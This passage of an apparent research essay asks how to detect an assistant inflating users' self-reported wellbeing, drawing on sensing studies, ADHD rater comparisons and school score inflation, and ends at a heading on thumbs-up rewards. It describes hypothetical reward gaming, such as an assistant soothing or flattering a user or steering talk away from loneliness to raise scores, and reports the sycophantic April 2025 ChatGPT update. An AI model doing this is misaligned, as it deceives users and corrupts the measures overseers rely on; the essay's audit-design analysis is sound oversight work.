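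An investigator can correct for this by dividing each measure by its own validity, but that multiplies the marker's noise by six, which makes the result useless for Nora alone. Averaging over thousands of users could reduce the noise enough, but the investigator would still need to know the validity precisely. If the marker's true validity were 0.12, the corrected marker would rise by only about 0.7 when wellbeing rose by 1, and part of the false gap would remain.

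Combining many features into a prediction of the self-report should raise validity, but it creates a new problem. An algorithm trained on questionnaire answers learns which answers go with which behaviour at the time of training. If a company retrains it after the assistant has inflated everyone's answers by 1 point, it will predict answers 1 point higher for the same sleep and steps, and the gap between predicted and reported wellbeing will disappear. So investigators have to train the algorithm before people start using the assistant and not retrain it afterwards. The University of Washington results suggest that an algorithm soon loses accuracy without retraining. A randomly assigned comparison group helps because the algorithm loses accuracy for both groups at once.

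### Comparing a person with their own past

Time at home can indicate different things about different people's wellbeing. Three evenings a week indoors may be a sign of withdrawal in someone who likes company, but may be needed rest for a nurse coming off a run of night shifts. If time at home went with lower wellbeing in half of all people and, equally strongly, with higher wellbeing in the other half, the correlation across everyone would be zero, even though the marker was informative about each person.

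Comparing people with their own past deals with part of this, because it removes lasting influences such as Nora's job and city. For this reason, Xu and colleagues subtracted each student's own median from each feature and divided by the range between that student's 5th and 95th percentiles, so that a value shows how unusual a day was for that student. An investigator testing an assistant should take the median and the range from the weeks before the person began using it, because a median that includes later weeks would already contain some of the change.

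A personal baseline shows that Nora is staying in more than she used to, but not whether that is good for her. To find out, an investigator would have to compare her past behaviour with her past answers about her wellbeing, and there are rarely enough answers. The Washington students gave about 12 each. With 12 pairs, an estimated correlation has a standard error of roughly a third, so only a very strong personal pattern would be distinguishable from chance.

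Some evidence suggests that activity is informative during treatment. *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions* (Kim, Bein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of depressed adults in which step counts and time away from home predicted relapse and poor response to therapy. Those patients were not using an assistant. Using one can change a marker without changing wellbeing. If Nora talks with her assistant in bed, she unlocks her phone more at night, and night-time unlocking is one of the two features that correlated most strongly with depression in the students' data.

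### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

A company that runs an assistant already has a record of users' behaviour in its chat logs. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues built 25 automatic classifiers to search such logs. In each, a language model answers yes, no or unsure to a question about a piece of conversation, such as whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 look for narrower cues and run only on conversations that a related broad classifier has flagged.

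OpenAI ran the classifiers on over 3 million conversations from a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and from "power users". Power users had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide a large change in the people most exposed to an assistant's influence.

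The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a short survey, but they could compare answers with classifier results only for the 400 or so respondents who held most of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers in more of their conversations, and they also expressed affection and sought support more often. The survey and classifier results therefore agreed in direction, but Phang and colleagues compared average rates between groups, which doesn't show how accurately the classifiers would place any one person. The survey also asked mainly how people saw ChatGPT, so the agreement supports the classifiers as a measure of attachment to the assistant, and Nora might be very attached to hers whether she is doing well or badly.

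Better evidence about wellbeing comes from the project's other half, a 28-day trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily and answered questionnaires about their lives. Participants who reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and those with more social contact showed fewer. People who started out emotionally dependent on chatbots or using them problematically showed no similar pattern, although the classifiers were built to find something closer to these problems than to loneliness or lack of social contact.

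In the trial, the researchers used classifiers to check messages one at a time and counted a conversation as showing a cue if any message did, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 message in 100, it would flag about 10 per cent of ten-message conversations and 63 per cent of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues acknowledged this bias and adjusted for it in a separate analysis. Without an adjustment, an assistant that only made conversations longer would appear to make its users more emotional.

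Logs and survey answers can also differ because they measure different things. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* summarises a study of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 12 per cent of the users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 93 per cent of users had at least one companion-like conversation in their logs. Both figures could be right, because someone can have such a conversation without companionship being their main reason for using the service.

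A chat log also differs from a step count in that the assistant writes half of it. Some of the ChatGPT classifiers examine the assistant's messages, and Phang and colleagues warn that a model's "personality" may affect the results. The user's half also depends on what the assistant asks. If it changes the subject whenever Nora mentions being alone, the loneliness classifier will fire less often even though she is just as lonely.

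### Usage logs and wellbeing among Claude users

The amount of use is easier to record than the content, and Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compares it with users' reports about their own lives. In March 2026 the company asked 2,192 users of its assistant Claude about their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves, and their relationships. In September, 624 of them answered again. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), minutes of use, active days, number of conversations and time since joining had little relationship to any of the four scores on Claude.ai, the general chat service, even for the heaviest users. With Claude Code, a tool for programmers, heavier use went with slightly higher life satisfaction and a slightly stronger sense of capability.

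Noise in the answers can't account for a correlation near zero, even though Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), reports that the questions had a reliability of 0.60 to 0.69 and that the usage logs covered 28 days. Reliability that low shrinks a correlation by about a fifth, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as about 0.24.

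Anthropic found a closer link with what it calls intentionality, meaning whether people use AI on purpose or out of habit. Intentionality correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. But people rated their own intentionality, so part of each correlation may come from the kind of rater bias found in the Toronto families. The usage logs don't have this bias, which may partly explain why they correlate much less with the self-reports.

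These findings don't rule out an effect from the amount of use. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both. If some people use Claude heavily because work is going well and others because they are lonely, the two patterns could cancel out. Results differ in other populations. Harvard Kennedy School describes a survey of over 20,000 US adults in which greater AI use went with more symptoms of depression, and in the OpenAI and MIT trial, time spent with ChatGPT correlated at −0.22 with the change in people's social contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used random assignment and found that two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness among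 ChatGPT users. Minutes of use therefore aren't valid enough to serve as the outside measure in a test for manipulation.

The follow-up compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. Over six months, life satisfaction barely changed, while the average score for capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. According to 凤凰网, people whose use of Claude had risen felt slightly more capable than before, so heavier use does not explain the fall. Lasting differences between people cannot explain the link between rising use and feeling more capable, but a new job might, by giving someone both more confidence and more to ask Claude. Only 28 per cent of the first group answered again, and they may differ from those who did not.

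凤凰网 reports that people who told Anthropic's interviewer that AI had weakened one of their skills did not rate themselves as less capable. The article attributes this to their still being able to finish their work with AI and counting its abilities as their own. If so, self-reported capability can stay high while unaided skill declines, without anyone lying or being flattered. Counting minutes of use would miss this gap, which a task done without the assistant would reveal.

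### The privacy cost

The markers that might be most useful to an investigator are also the most intrusive. The Washington app collected location and call records around the clock, and its Bluetooth scans detected the devices of nearby people who had not joined the study. Xu and colleagues paid students up to $245 a year, and they release only processed features, and only to researchers with approved access. A service that offered such terms to all its users would get data only from those who accepted, who may differ from those who refused.

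OpenAI limited the intrusion by letting only software read the conversations and by storing the resulting categories without the text. As a result, nobody can go back to a flagged conversation and see what happened, which is how an investigator would distinguish covert influence from honest help. This was possible in the trial, where participants had consented to closer analysis. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to join. Consent to research would not by itself stop a company from using the same sensor data to train its assistant, so users would need a separate promise that it won't. The test also depends on that promise, because a marker used in the training reward is no longer a held-out measure.

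## ADHD treatment trials with blinded and unblinded raters

Asking a relative how someone is doing is less intrusive than logging that person's phone. Researchers have already compared what different raters report about the same treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition in which people are unusually inattentive, restless or impulsive for their age. Trials usually measure ADHD in children by asking parents or teachers to rate the child. Many parents know whether their child got the treatment, and some have spent weeks delivering it themselves, so they have reason to see an improvement. A blinded rater doesn't know whether the child got the treatment.

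These raters all describe someone else, so the trials contain hardly any self-reports. But a parent who has taken a course on managing a child's behaviour is like Nora in that the treatment acted directly on the person answering the questions.

### Two effects for each treatment

Sonuga-Barke, Brandeis and colleagues (2013), in *Nonpharmacological Interventions for ADHD*, combined 54 randomised trials of six non-drug treatments for people aged 3 to 18. They analysed the trials once using the "most proximal" rating and again using the best "probably blinded" rating. The most proximal rating came from whoever was closest to the treatment, which meant a teacher if it took place at school and usually a parent otherwise. For a treatment at home without a placebo, a probably blinded rating could come from a teacher or an independent observer, but not a parent. In a placebo-controlled trial it could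 also come from a parent, because the parents didn't know what their child was getting.

The effect size is the average improvement in the treated group minus that in the control group, divided by the standard deviation of scores before treatment. The table gives both effects Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found for each treatment.

| Treatment | Trials (with a blinded rating) | Effect, closest rater | Effect, probably blinded rater |
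|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination diets | 7 (5) | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| Avoiding artificial food colours | 8 (8) | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Fatty acid supplements | 11 (11) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Cognitive training (computer exercises for memory or attention) | 6 (5) | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Neurofeedback (practice at changing one's own brain activity, shown on a screen) | 8 (4) | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Behavioural treatment, mostly training for parents | 15 (7) | 0.40 | 0.02 |

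The paper's abstract gives 0.48 for elimination diets, apparently a misprint for 1.48. All six effects were statistically significant when the closest rater assessed the outcome, but only the effects for food colours and fatty acids were significant when the rater was probably blinded.

Those two treatments are a rough check on the method. Most of their trials used placebos, so the parents were usually blinded too, and changing the rater made little difference. The large drops came with treatments that the closest rater often knew about.

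But the two columns don't cover the same trials. Fewer than half of the behavioural trials had a blinded rating, so part of the drop from 0.40 to 0.02 could be due to the change in trials rather than to blinding. The drop for elimination diets came largely from losing two trials with very large effects. One had no blinding. In the other, a paediatrician assessed the children without knowing their groups, but relied partly on accounts from parents who did.

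An effect can also be significant with one rater and not with another even when the two estimates don't differ significantly from each other. If the columns were independent estimates, the drop for behavioural treatment would be about 2.0 standard errors, right at the usual threshold for significance, and the drops for cognitive training and neurofeedback would be about 1.4. Many of the same children contribute to both estimates, which probably makes the real comparison somewhat more precise. Even so, the evidence in 2013 was weaker than it first appears from the table.

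The figure for behavioural treatments also depends on the comparison groups. In the largest trial, over 70 per cent of the comparison group were taking ADHD medication, which has much larger effects than blinded raters found for any of the treatments. When Sonuga-Barke and colleagues kept only the five trials with little or no medication, the blinded effect rose to 0.15 but was still not significant.

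### Later trials

Members of the same research network, the European ADHD Guidelines Group, have since repeated the comparison with more trials. *Cognitive Training for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2015) reported that cognitive training had an effect on total symptoms of 0.37 with the closest raters and 0.20 with blinded ones. The next update, *Computerized cognitive training in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* by Westwood, Parlatini and colleagues (2023), included 36 trials and reported a blinded effect of 0.12.

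Both neurofeedback effects have also shrunk since 2013, but a gap of about 0.2 remains between them. In *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues found a blinded effect of 0.04 across 20 trials with 1,207 participants, while the closest raters reported effects of 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the symptoms. Neurofeedback is the most disputed of these treatments, and the network's own guidance, *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*, acknowledges that research groups disagree about which trials, protocols and outcomes to count. The blinded effect was 0.21 in the nine trials that used established protocols.

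Blinded raters do notice some improvements. Daley, Van der Oord and colleagues extended the analysis of behavioural treatment to other outcomes. With probably blinded ratings, the effect was 0.63 on positive parenting and 0.31 on children's conduct problems. So the parents had seen a real change in the family, and perhaps some of them mistook a drop in their child's arguing for better concentration.

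### What random assignment removes

Suppose a symptom scale has a standard deviation of 10 points. Parents report that symptoms fell by 7 points in the treated group and 3 in the control group, while teachers report falls of 3.2 and 3. The effect of treatment is then 4 points (0.40 standard deviations) by the parents' ratings and 0.2 points (0.02 standard deviations) by the teachers', the same as for behavioural treatment in the table.

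Random assignment cancels whatever the two groups have in common, including the raters' strictness or leniency and the 3-point fall that happens without treatment. That fall may occur because children grow older or because families joined the trial when things were at their worst. Apart from chance, the remaining difference of 3.8 points must come from being in one group or the other. The treatment may have changed how parents judge their children, or it may have changed behaviour that parents see and teachers don't. Teachers' ratings may also be less sensitive to a change that both parents and teachers could see.

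Sonuga-Barke and colleagues doubt that insensitivity in the teachers' ratings explains much of the gap. A trial loses precision if a different teacher gives the second rating, but the teachers' ratings clearly showed change for some treatments. They think it more likely that parents who had put time and hope into a treatment overrated its benefits.

Being in the control group can also affect parents' ratings. Eight of the 15 behavioural trials compared treatment with a waiting list, and parents who know they are still waiting may rate their child more negatively. This would widen the gap even if parents in the treatment group rated their children accurately.

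### Different settings, different behaviour

The main objection is that both raters may be right. Parent training changes what happens at home, such as how parents give instructions and what follows when a child ignores them. A child could become much easier to live with but behave exactly as before in class. The teacher would then correctly report no change, and the parents' 0.40 would also be accurate. Anyone who treated the teacher as the neutral judge would dismiss a treatment that worked.

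Disagreement between people who rate the same child is normal. De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The validity of the multi-informant approach*, combined 341 studies and found an average correlation of 0.28 between informants, the same as in an earlier meta-analysis of 119 studies. Agreement is higher for adults. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* gives average correlations of about 0.43 between adults' self-reports and informants' reports of emotional problems, close to the figure for wellbeing.

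A correlation of 0.28 could come from children behaving differently in different places or from raters making mistakes. De Los Reyes's *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research* reports that two people who see a child in the same setting agree more than two who see the child in different settings, which is evidence for the first explanation. It also reports that parents' low mood, the most studied bias, accounts for very little of the disagreement. But parents can also have motives that bias their ratings, such as not wanting to admit that a child is disruptive.

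De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, recommend separating meaningful disagreement from error by checking it against a measure that comes from neither informant, such as trained observers' ratings, a performance task or a physiological reading. If only the teacher reports a problem, and observers also see it in some situations but not others, the disagreement carries information about the child, a pattern they call Diverging Operations. If the disagreement corresponds to nothing outside the two questionnaires, it probably reflects error or bias, which they call Compensating Operations. They describe one study of preschool children in which disruptive behaviour reported by only the parent or only the teacher corresponded to behaviour that observers saw in particular contexts.

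They conclude that researchers who study young people's mental health should stop testing informants' reports for measurement invariance, because such tests treat any difference between raters as a fault in the measurement. The same objection applies to wellbeing. If the average self-report rises and the average informant report doesn't, an investigator who calls the difference a shift in the self-report's intercept has assumed that informants could have seen the improvement.

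Still, most of this evidence concerns which children have problems and where, not whether raters judge the effects of a treatment correctly. A parent and a teacher could both describe a child accurately before treatment, and the parent could still overstate the child's progress afterward, having spent every Tuesday evening on the course.

A direct test of whether children improved only at home needs blinded ratings from the setting where the treatment took place. In four of the behavioural trials that Sonuga-Barke and colleagues analysed, trained observers visited homes without knowing the child's group, and their ratings showed no significant benefit. This counts against the idea that the improvement was limited to the home, although a visit samples family life only briefly and a child may behave differently with a stranger in the room.

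For cognitive training, the evidence points the other way. Westwood and colleagues found a blinded effect on inattention of 0.40 in five trials that measured it in the treatment setting, and 0.09 in nine that measured it elsewhere. If this difference is real, part of the gap seen in earlier reviews came from a real improvement that did not carry over to other settings. But the five trials had only 167 participants, and the difference is about 1.7 standard errors. In eight trials, the researchers also replaced the blinded rating furthest from the treatment with the closest one available, and their conclusions did not change. There were too few neurofeedback trials to test whether the setting mattered. Biased judgement and differences in setting probably both contribute to the gap, in proportions that vary by treatment.

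### Agreement about change after an exercise programme

ADHD symptoms are very different from life satisfaction. *Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning*, a 16-week exercise study of older adults, is more relevant here because participants and informants both rated the participant's life satisfaction before and after. More than half of the informants were romantic partners, and on average the informants had known the participant for 33 years. Of the 117 who answered at the start, 84 answered again.

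The paper reports that participants' ability to handle money fell by 0.55 in their own ratings and rose by 0.55 in informants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. These can't be average changes, because the informants' average at the start was already 0.98. They are the statistical model's predictions for a participant and informant whose ratings both started at zero. For a pair with average starting ratings, the published coefficients imply almost no change in either rating. The money questions also had low reliability, 0.46 for participants and 0.42 for informants.

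By the same calculation, participants and informants both reported small average improvements on the other two outcomes. Life satisfaction rose by roughly 0.1 of a point on a seven-point scale, and problems with daily functioning fell slightly. The two groups did not contradict each other about the average change, but changes this small left little room for disagreement.

The study also does not report how closely the changes described by participants and informants correlated, so it is unclear whether the informants noticed which participants had improved. Among stroke patients and their relatives, agreement on change was often poor. The trial randomly assigned people to gentler or harder exercise, but the analysis pools the two groups. Without a comparison, the small improvements could come from exercise, the passing of four months or everyone's hopes for the programme.

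### The same comparison for an assistant

A company could add blinded informants to the randomised comparison suggested earlier, between an assistant trained on wellbeing reports and the same assistant trained without them. Before the trial, each consenting user would name two or three informants, and nobody would tell the informants which version the user had. The company would then compare the effects on self-reports and on informants' ratings. If the version trained on wellbeing reports raised self-reports by 0.30 standard deviations and informants' ratings by 0.05, the gap would be 0.25 standard deviations.

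Hiding from users which version of the assistant they have would help less than blinding parents does in the ADHD trials. Much of the suspected bias in those trials comes from knowing about the treatment, so a parent who doesn't know is a much better judge. But an assistant can flatter a user such as Nora even if she doesn't know how the company trained it. Secrecy would still make hope and disappointment about equal in the two groups, so any remaining inflation in self-reported wellbeing would come from what the assistant does in conversation.

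The informants' blinding could fail in the way the paediatrician's did. If Nora keeps telling her sister how much better she feels with the new assistant, her sister may guess which version Nora has and adjust her rating. Investigators can ask informants at the end which version they think the user had. If informants guess right more often than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the gap may understate how inflated the self-reports are.

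To address the objection about settings, the company could choose informants who see different parts of the user's life. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* describes a model that uses reports from young people, their parents and observers outside the home to separate three things: what all the raters agree on, what depends on the setting, and what depends on whether people are rating themselves. For Nora, the outside raters might be a partner and a colleague. If she has become calmer in the evenings, her partner might notice even if her colleague doesn't. Inflated self-reports alone would leave both outside ratings unchanged, but so would relief that she keeps entirely to herself.

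The analysis should use the same users for both effects, unlike the 2013 comparison, and test the difference between the effects directly. It should also report each effect separately, because a gap of 0.25 could equally mean that self-reports stayed level while informants' ratings fell. In *Whose School Is Safe?*, a study of 63 education systems, for example, what mattered was a low report from the children. Analysing only the difference between adults' and children's reports would have made disagreement look like a warning sign.

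An informant effect near zero means little unless informants can detect a real improvement of the size in question. In the ADHD research, the diet trials and the results on parenting showed that blinded raters could detect change. A trial of assistants could include a third group who receive something already known to help, such as therapy for insomnia. If informants noticed no improvement in that group either, the lack of a noticed improvement in Nora's group would be weak evidence about the assistant.

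## School test scores checked against an audit exam

Parents in the ADHD trials may have hoped to see their child improve, but nobody rewarded them for reporting it. American schools are a closer parallel to an assistant trained on wellbeing reports, because by the 1990s several states were rewarding and punishing schools based on their pupils' scores on a state test. This gave teachers a reason to raise their pupils' scores, as the assistant has a reason to raise its users' wellbeing reports, and they could do so without teaching the pupils more.

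Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the pupils' learning warrants. Researchers look for it by comparing scores on the state test with scores on an audit exam, a second exam in the same subject that has few or no consequences for anyone.

### Texas in the 1990s

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) examined the rise in Texas test scores that had become known as the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The audit exam was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam that only a sample of pupils take.

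Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' average reading score rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS and by 0.13 on NAEP, so the gap between the two tests widened by 0.18. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but only 0.15 on NAEP. NAEP reading scores rose by about as much in the rest of the country, so even the NAEP gains may have had little to do with Texas policy.

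In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national rise. An audit exam can therefore confirm a real improvement as well as expose an inflated one, although the TAAS gains over a similar period were much larger.

The gap between Black and white pupils also differed between the two exams. On NAEP, the average Black fourth-grader scored a full standard deviation below the average white fourth-grader in reading in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. Another possible reason is that some pupils were already near the maximum TAAS score and had little room to improve. The same could happen on a 0-to-10 wellbeing scale, where an assistant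 can raise a lonely user's 4 much further than a contented user's 9.

Klein and colleagues had become suspicious of the TAAS after giving three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual pupils, TAAS scores correlated with the other tests at 0.42 to 0.53. Among school averages, those correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.21, while the other tests still correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. One would expect this pattern if some schools inflated their scores much more than others. Better pupils would still score higher within their own school, but comparisons between schools would mean little. The schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from them. An investigator could still run the same check on an assistant by correlating average self-reports with average informant reports across groups of users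 who used different versions of it.

### How scores rise without learning

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) distinguishes two ways of inflating scores besides cheating. One is reallocation, in which teachers spend more time on what the test covers and less on what it leaves out. Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics and the test covers five. If pupils improve by 10 points on the tested topics and get worse by 6 on the others, the test score rises by 10 points while their average across the course rises by 2. The other 8 points are inflation, even though the pupils did get better at everything on the test.

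Teachers who coach pupils for a test concentrate on details of it that don't matter elsewhere. Exam questions about right-angled triangles usually have whole-number answers, so one preparation book told Massachusetts pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does this can answer such questions without understanding Pythagoras' theorem.

An assistant could do something similar to either. If the questionnaire asks Nora how calm she is but not how often she sees her friends, the assistant could soothe her every evening while her friendships lapse. Or it could change only how she interprets the words "satisfied with your life".

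Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) report in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky educators themselves credited their schools' first gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Cheating also raises scores. In *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, Andrews (2016) describes how graders of New York's high school exit exams raised the scores of 40 per cent of the pupils who had just missed a pass. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the exams' design and decentralised scoring in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, and report that later reforms ended it.

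Koretz and Béguin see score inflation as an example of Campbell's law. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people base decisions on a number, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. But he thought achievement tests could be valuable under normal teaching, according to *What Is Campbell's Law?* (2012) on Diane Ravitch's blog. A test's validity can therefore change once people start teaching to it. The validity of about 0.6 found in the Toronto families likewise comes from self-reports that nobody was trying to raise, and validity could be much lower after an assistant has trained on such reports.

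### Separating inflation from differences in coverage

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* challenges the Texas study by arguing that scores should rise faster on a test that matches the state's curriculum than on a more general one. Klein and colleagues can't rule out this explanation because they did not compare the content of the two exams in detail. They ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country, which is a fair question but doesn't show how much of the gap was due to inflation.

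Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) had a better answer in an earlier study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They worked in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial test, "Test C", with another, "Test B". Four years after the district dropped Test C, they gave it to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the typical school's mathematics score as a grade equivalent, in which 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

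| Year | Test | Was it the district's own test? | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes, in its last year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Yes, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Yes, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | No, the researchers gave it | 3.83 |

The district's own results showed pupils back at their 1986 level by 1990, but on Test C they were four months behind the pupils of 1986. A difference in coverage can't explain this, because both groups took the same test. Nor can the schools' ethnic make-up, which on average hardly changed. When Koretz and colleagues adjusted the 1990 Test C result to norms about as recent as Test B's, it fell to 3.7, six months below that year's Test B score.

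Third-graders might not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. It didn't count either, but the pupils' scores differed from their official results by no more than a month. Lack of effort therefore can't explain much of the six-month difference, though the extra practice could have hidden a small effect.

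The researchers also wrote a new test that covered the same content as Test B but used other formats, such as open-ended questions. Pupils anywhere might find those formats harder, so the researchers first used two other districts, where Test B did not have high stakes, to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this adjustment, pupils in the original district still scored seven months lower on the new test in mathematics and three months lower in reading. They had apparently learned to answer Test B's questions better than they had learned the material.

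Reading results were less consistent. The typical school's Test C score fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, as in mathematics. But its Test B score never recovered from the drop in 1987, and by 1990 the typical school did about equally well on both tests. So pressure to raise a score doesn't always inflate it.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the 1991 study doesn't identify the district or the tests, and that there is little other evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Outsiders can't check the study because Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised.

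Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* that New York's average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much on the state test over three years as it did on NAEP over a four-year period that included them. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents publicly called the state results misleading. Such a ratio can be large just because the NAEP gain was tiny, so differences in standard deviations are easier to interpret. The same paper cites a state where fourth-grade reading scores rose by about 0.75 standard deviations on the state test but not at all on NAEP.

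### Why NAEP stayed informative

Schools had little to gain from preparing pupils for NAEP. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a principal could not have earned a bonus for a good result. Each pupil in the sample answers only some of the questions, so the exam can cover far more material than any one pupil could finish. Trained consultants run the sessions, whereas Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own classes.

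New questions do not stop pupils from practising on past papers if they closely resemble the old ones, as the yearly TAAS questions in Texas did. Test developers have a reason to keep questions similar. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, explains that nobody can compare results from two years without knowing how hard at least some of the questions are, which means that pupils must have answered them before. Many tests therefore repeat 20 per cent or more of the previous year's questions, and teachers can drill pupils on those. Neal proposes using a predictable test without stakes to track achievement over time and a separate, unpredictable test that only ranks pupils to decide teachers' rewards.

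The company that runs Nora's assistant could adopt the same division by using a held-out measure, one that plays no part in the reward used to train the assistant. This could be informants' answers, if an outside organisation collected them from a random sample of users and the company never used them to choose between versions of the assistant or to set staff bonuses. Rewarding the company for a small gap would defeat the purpose by giving it a reason to influence the informants too.

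Test B is an example of a measure that stopped being independent. In 1987 the district's teachers had little experience with it, so it was a fairly good check on the old Test C scores. After it became the test that counted, mathematics scores rose by six months in three years, particularly between 1987 and 1988.

NAEP has not become a high-stakes test in this way, though Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes". NAEP began publishing state comparisons in the 1990s, and since the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, states have had to take part to receive certain federal funds. Low scores bring no automatic penalty, but they can embarrass a state.

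An audit can also mislead because of who takes it. Kentucky's average NAEP score in fourth-grade reading rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. Over the same period, the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the exam, mainly because of disabilities, rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent, according to an analysis by Wise. Leaving out more weak readers raises the average even if nobody reads better. Wise used the state test, which the excluded pupils had taken, to estimate how they would have scored on NAEP. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that there was still a gain after this adjustment. A company auditing its assistant should likewise record which users and informants drop out, and use other data to learn what it can about them.

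### Audit questions inside the main test

NAEP covers only a few grades and isn't held every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore suggested putting audit questions into the state test itself. Some would cover topics that the test usually leaves out, and others would present familiar topics in an unfamiliar way. For instance, a question about a right-angled triangle whose sides aren't whole numbers would be hard for a pupil who had only memorised the 3:4:5 triangle.

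Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried this in New York in three grades. Because the audit questions might have been harder than the ordinary ones, they tested whether the gap in scores between the two was larger for pupils whom teachers had most reason to coach, such as those who had narrowly missed the "proficient" level the year before. They found a larger gap in many of the trials but not in others. The trials had little statistical power, partly because in one of the three studies the state allowed at most four audit questions per test form.

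For wellbeing, this method would catch an assistant that had taught users to answer particular questions more favourably. If a user's scores rose on familiar questions but not on new ones about the same parts of life, the company would have reason to investigate. The method would miss an influence that raised a user's scores on all questions, including new ones, so the company would still need reports from people who know the user.

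### Where the comparison fails

Anyone who doubts a pupil's mathematics score can test her directly by setting another problem, and believing that she is good at mathematics won't help her solve it. Nobody can test Nora's wellbeing this way. Her sister's report and her own sleep records are much weaker evidence about it than NAEP is about arithmetic.

The audit is also easier to influence in Nora's case. A Texas teacher who drilled a class for the TAAS didn't affect the same pupils' NAEP scores, except perhaps by taking time from other lessons. Nora's assistant can affect the outside evidence without trying to, by influencing what she tells her sister and how she spends her evenings. Koretz and colleagues could give third-graders the district's old test to see how much they knew, but an investigator who gives Nora her March questionnaire again in June will get answers based on her June standards.

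## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and approval ratings in Claude conversations

Critics of the Texas test scores could point to results from a second exam, NAEP. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, however, the main evidence against the update was some expert testers' impression that it "felt" slightly off. Users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days.

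The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic, meaning that its replies pleased users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The episode concerns ratings of the assistant, so it can't show that anyone's wellbeing reports were inflated, but it is a real case of a company having to choose between its users' approval and someone else's judgement.

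### Thumbs-up as a training reward

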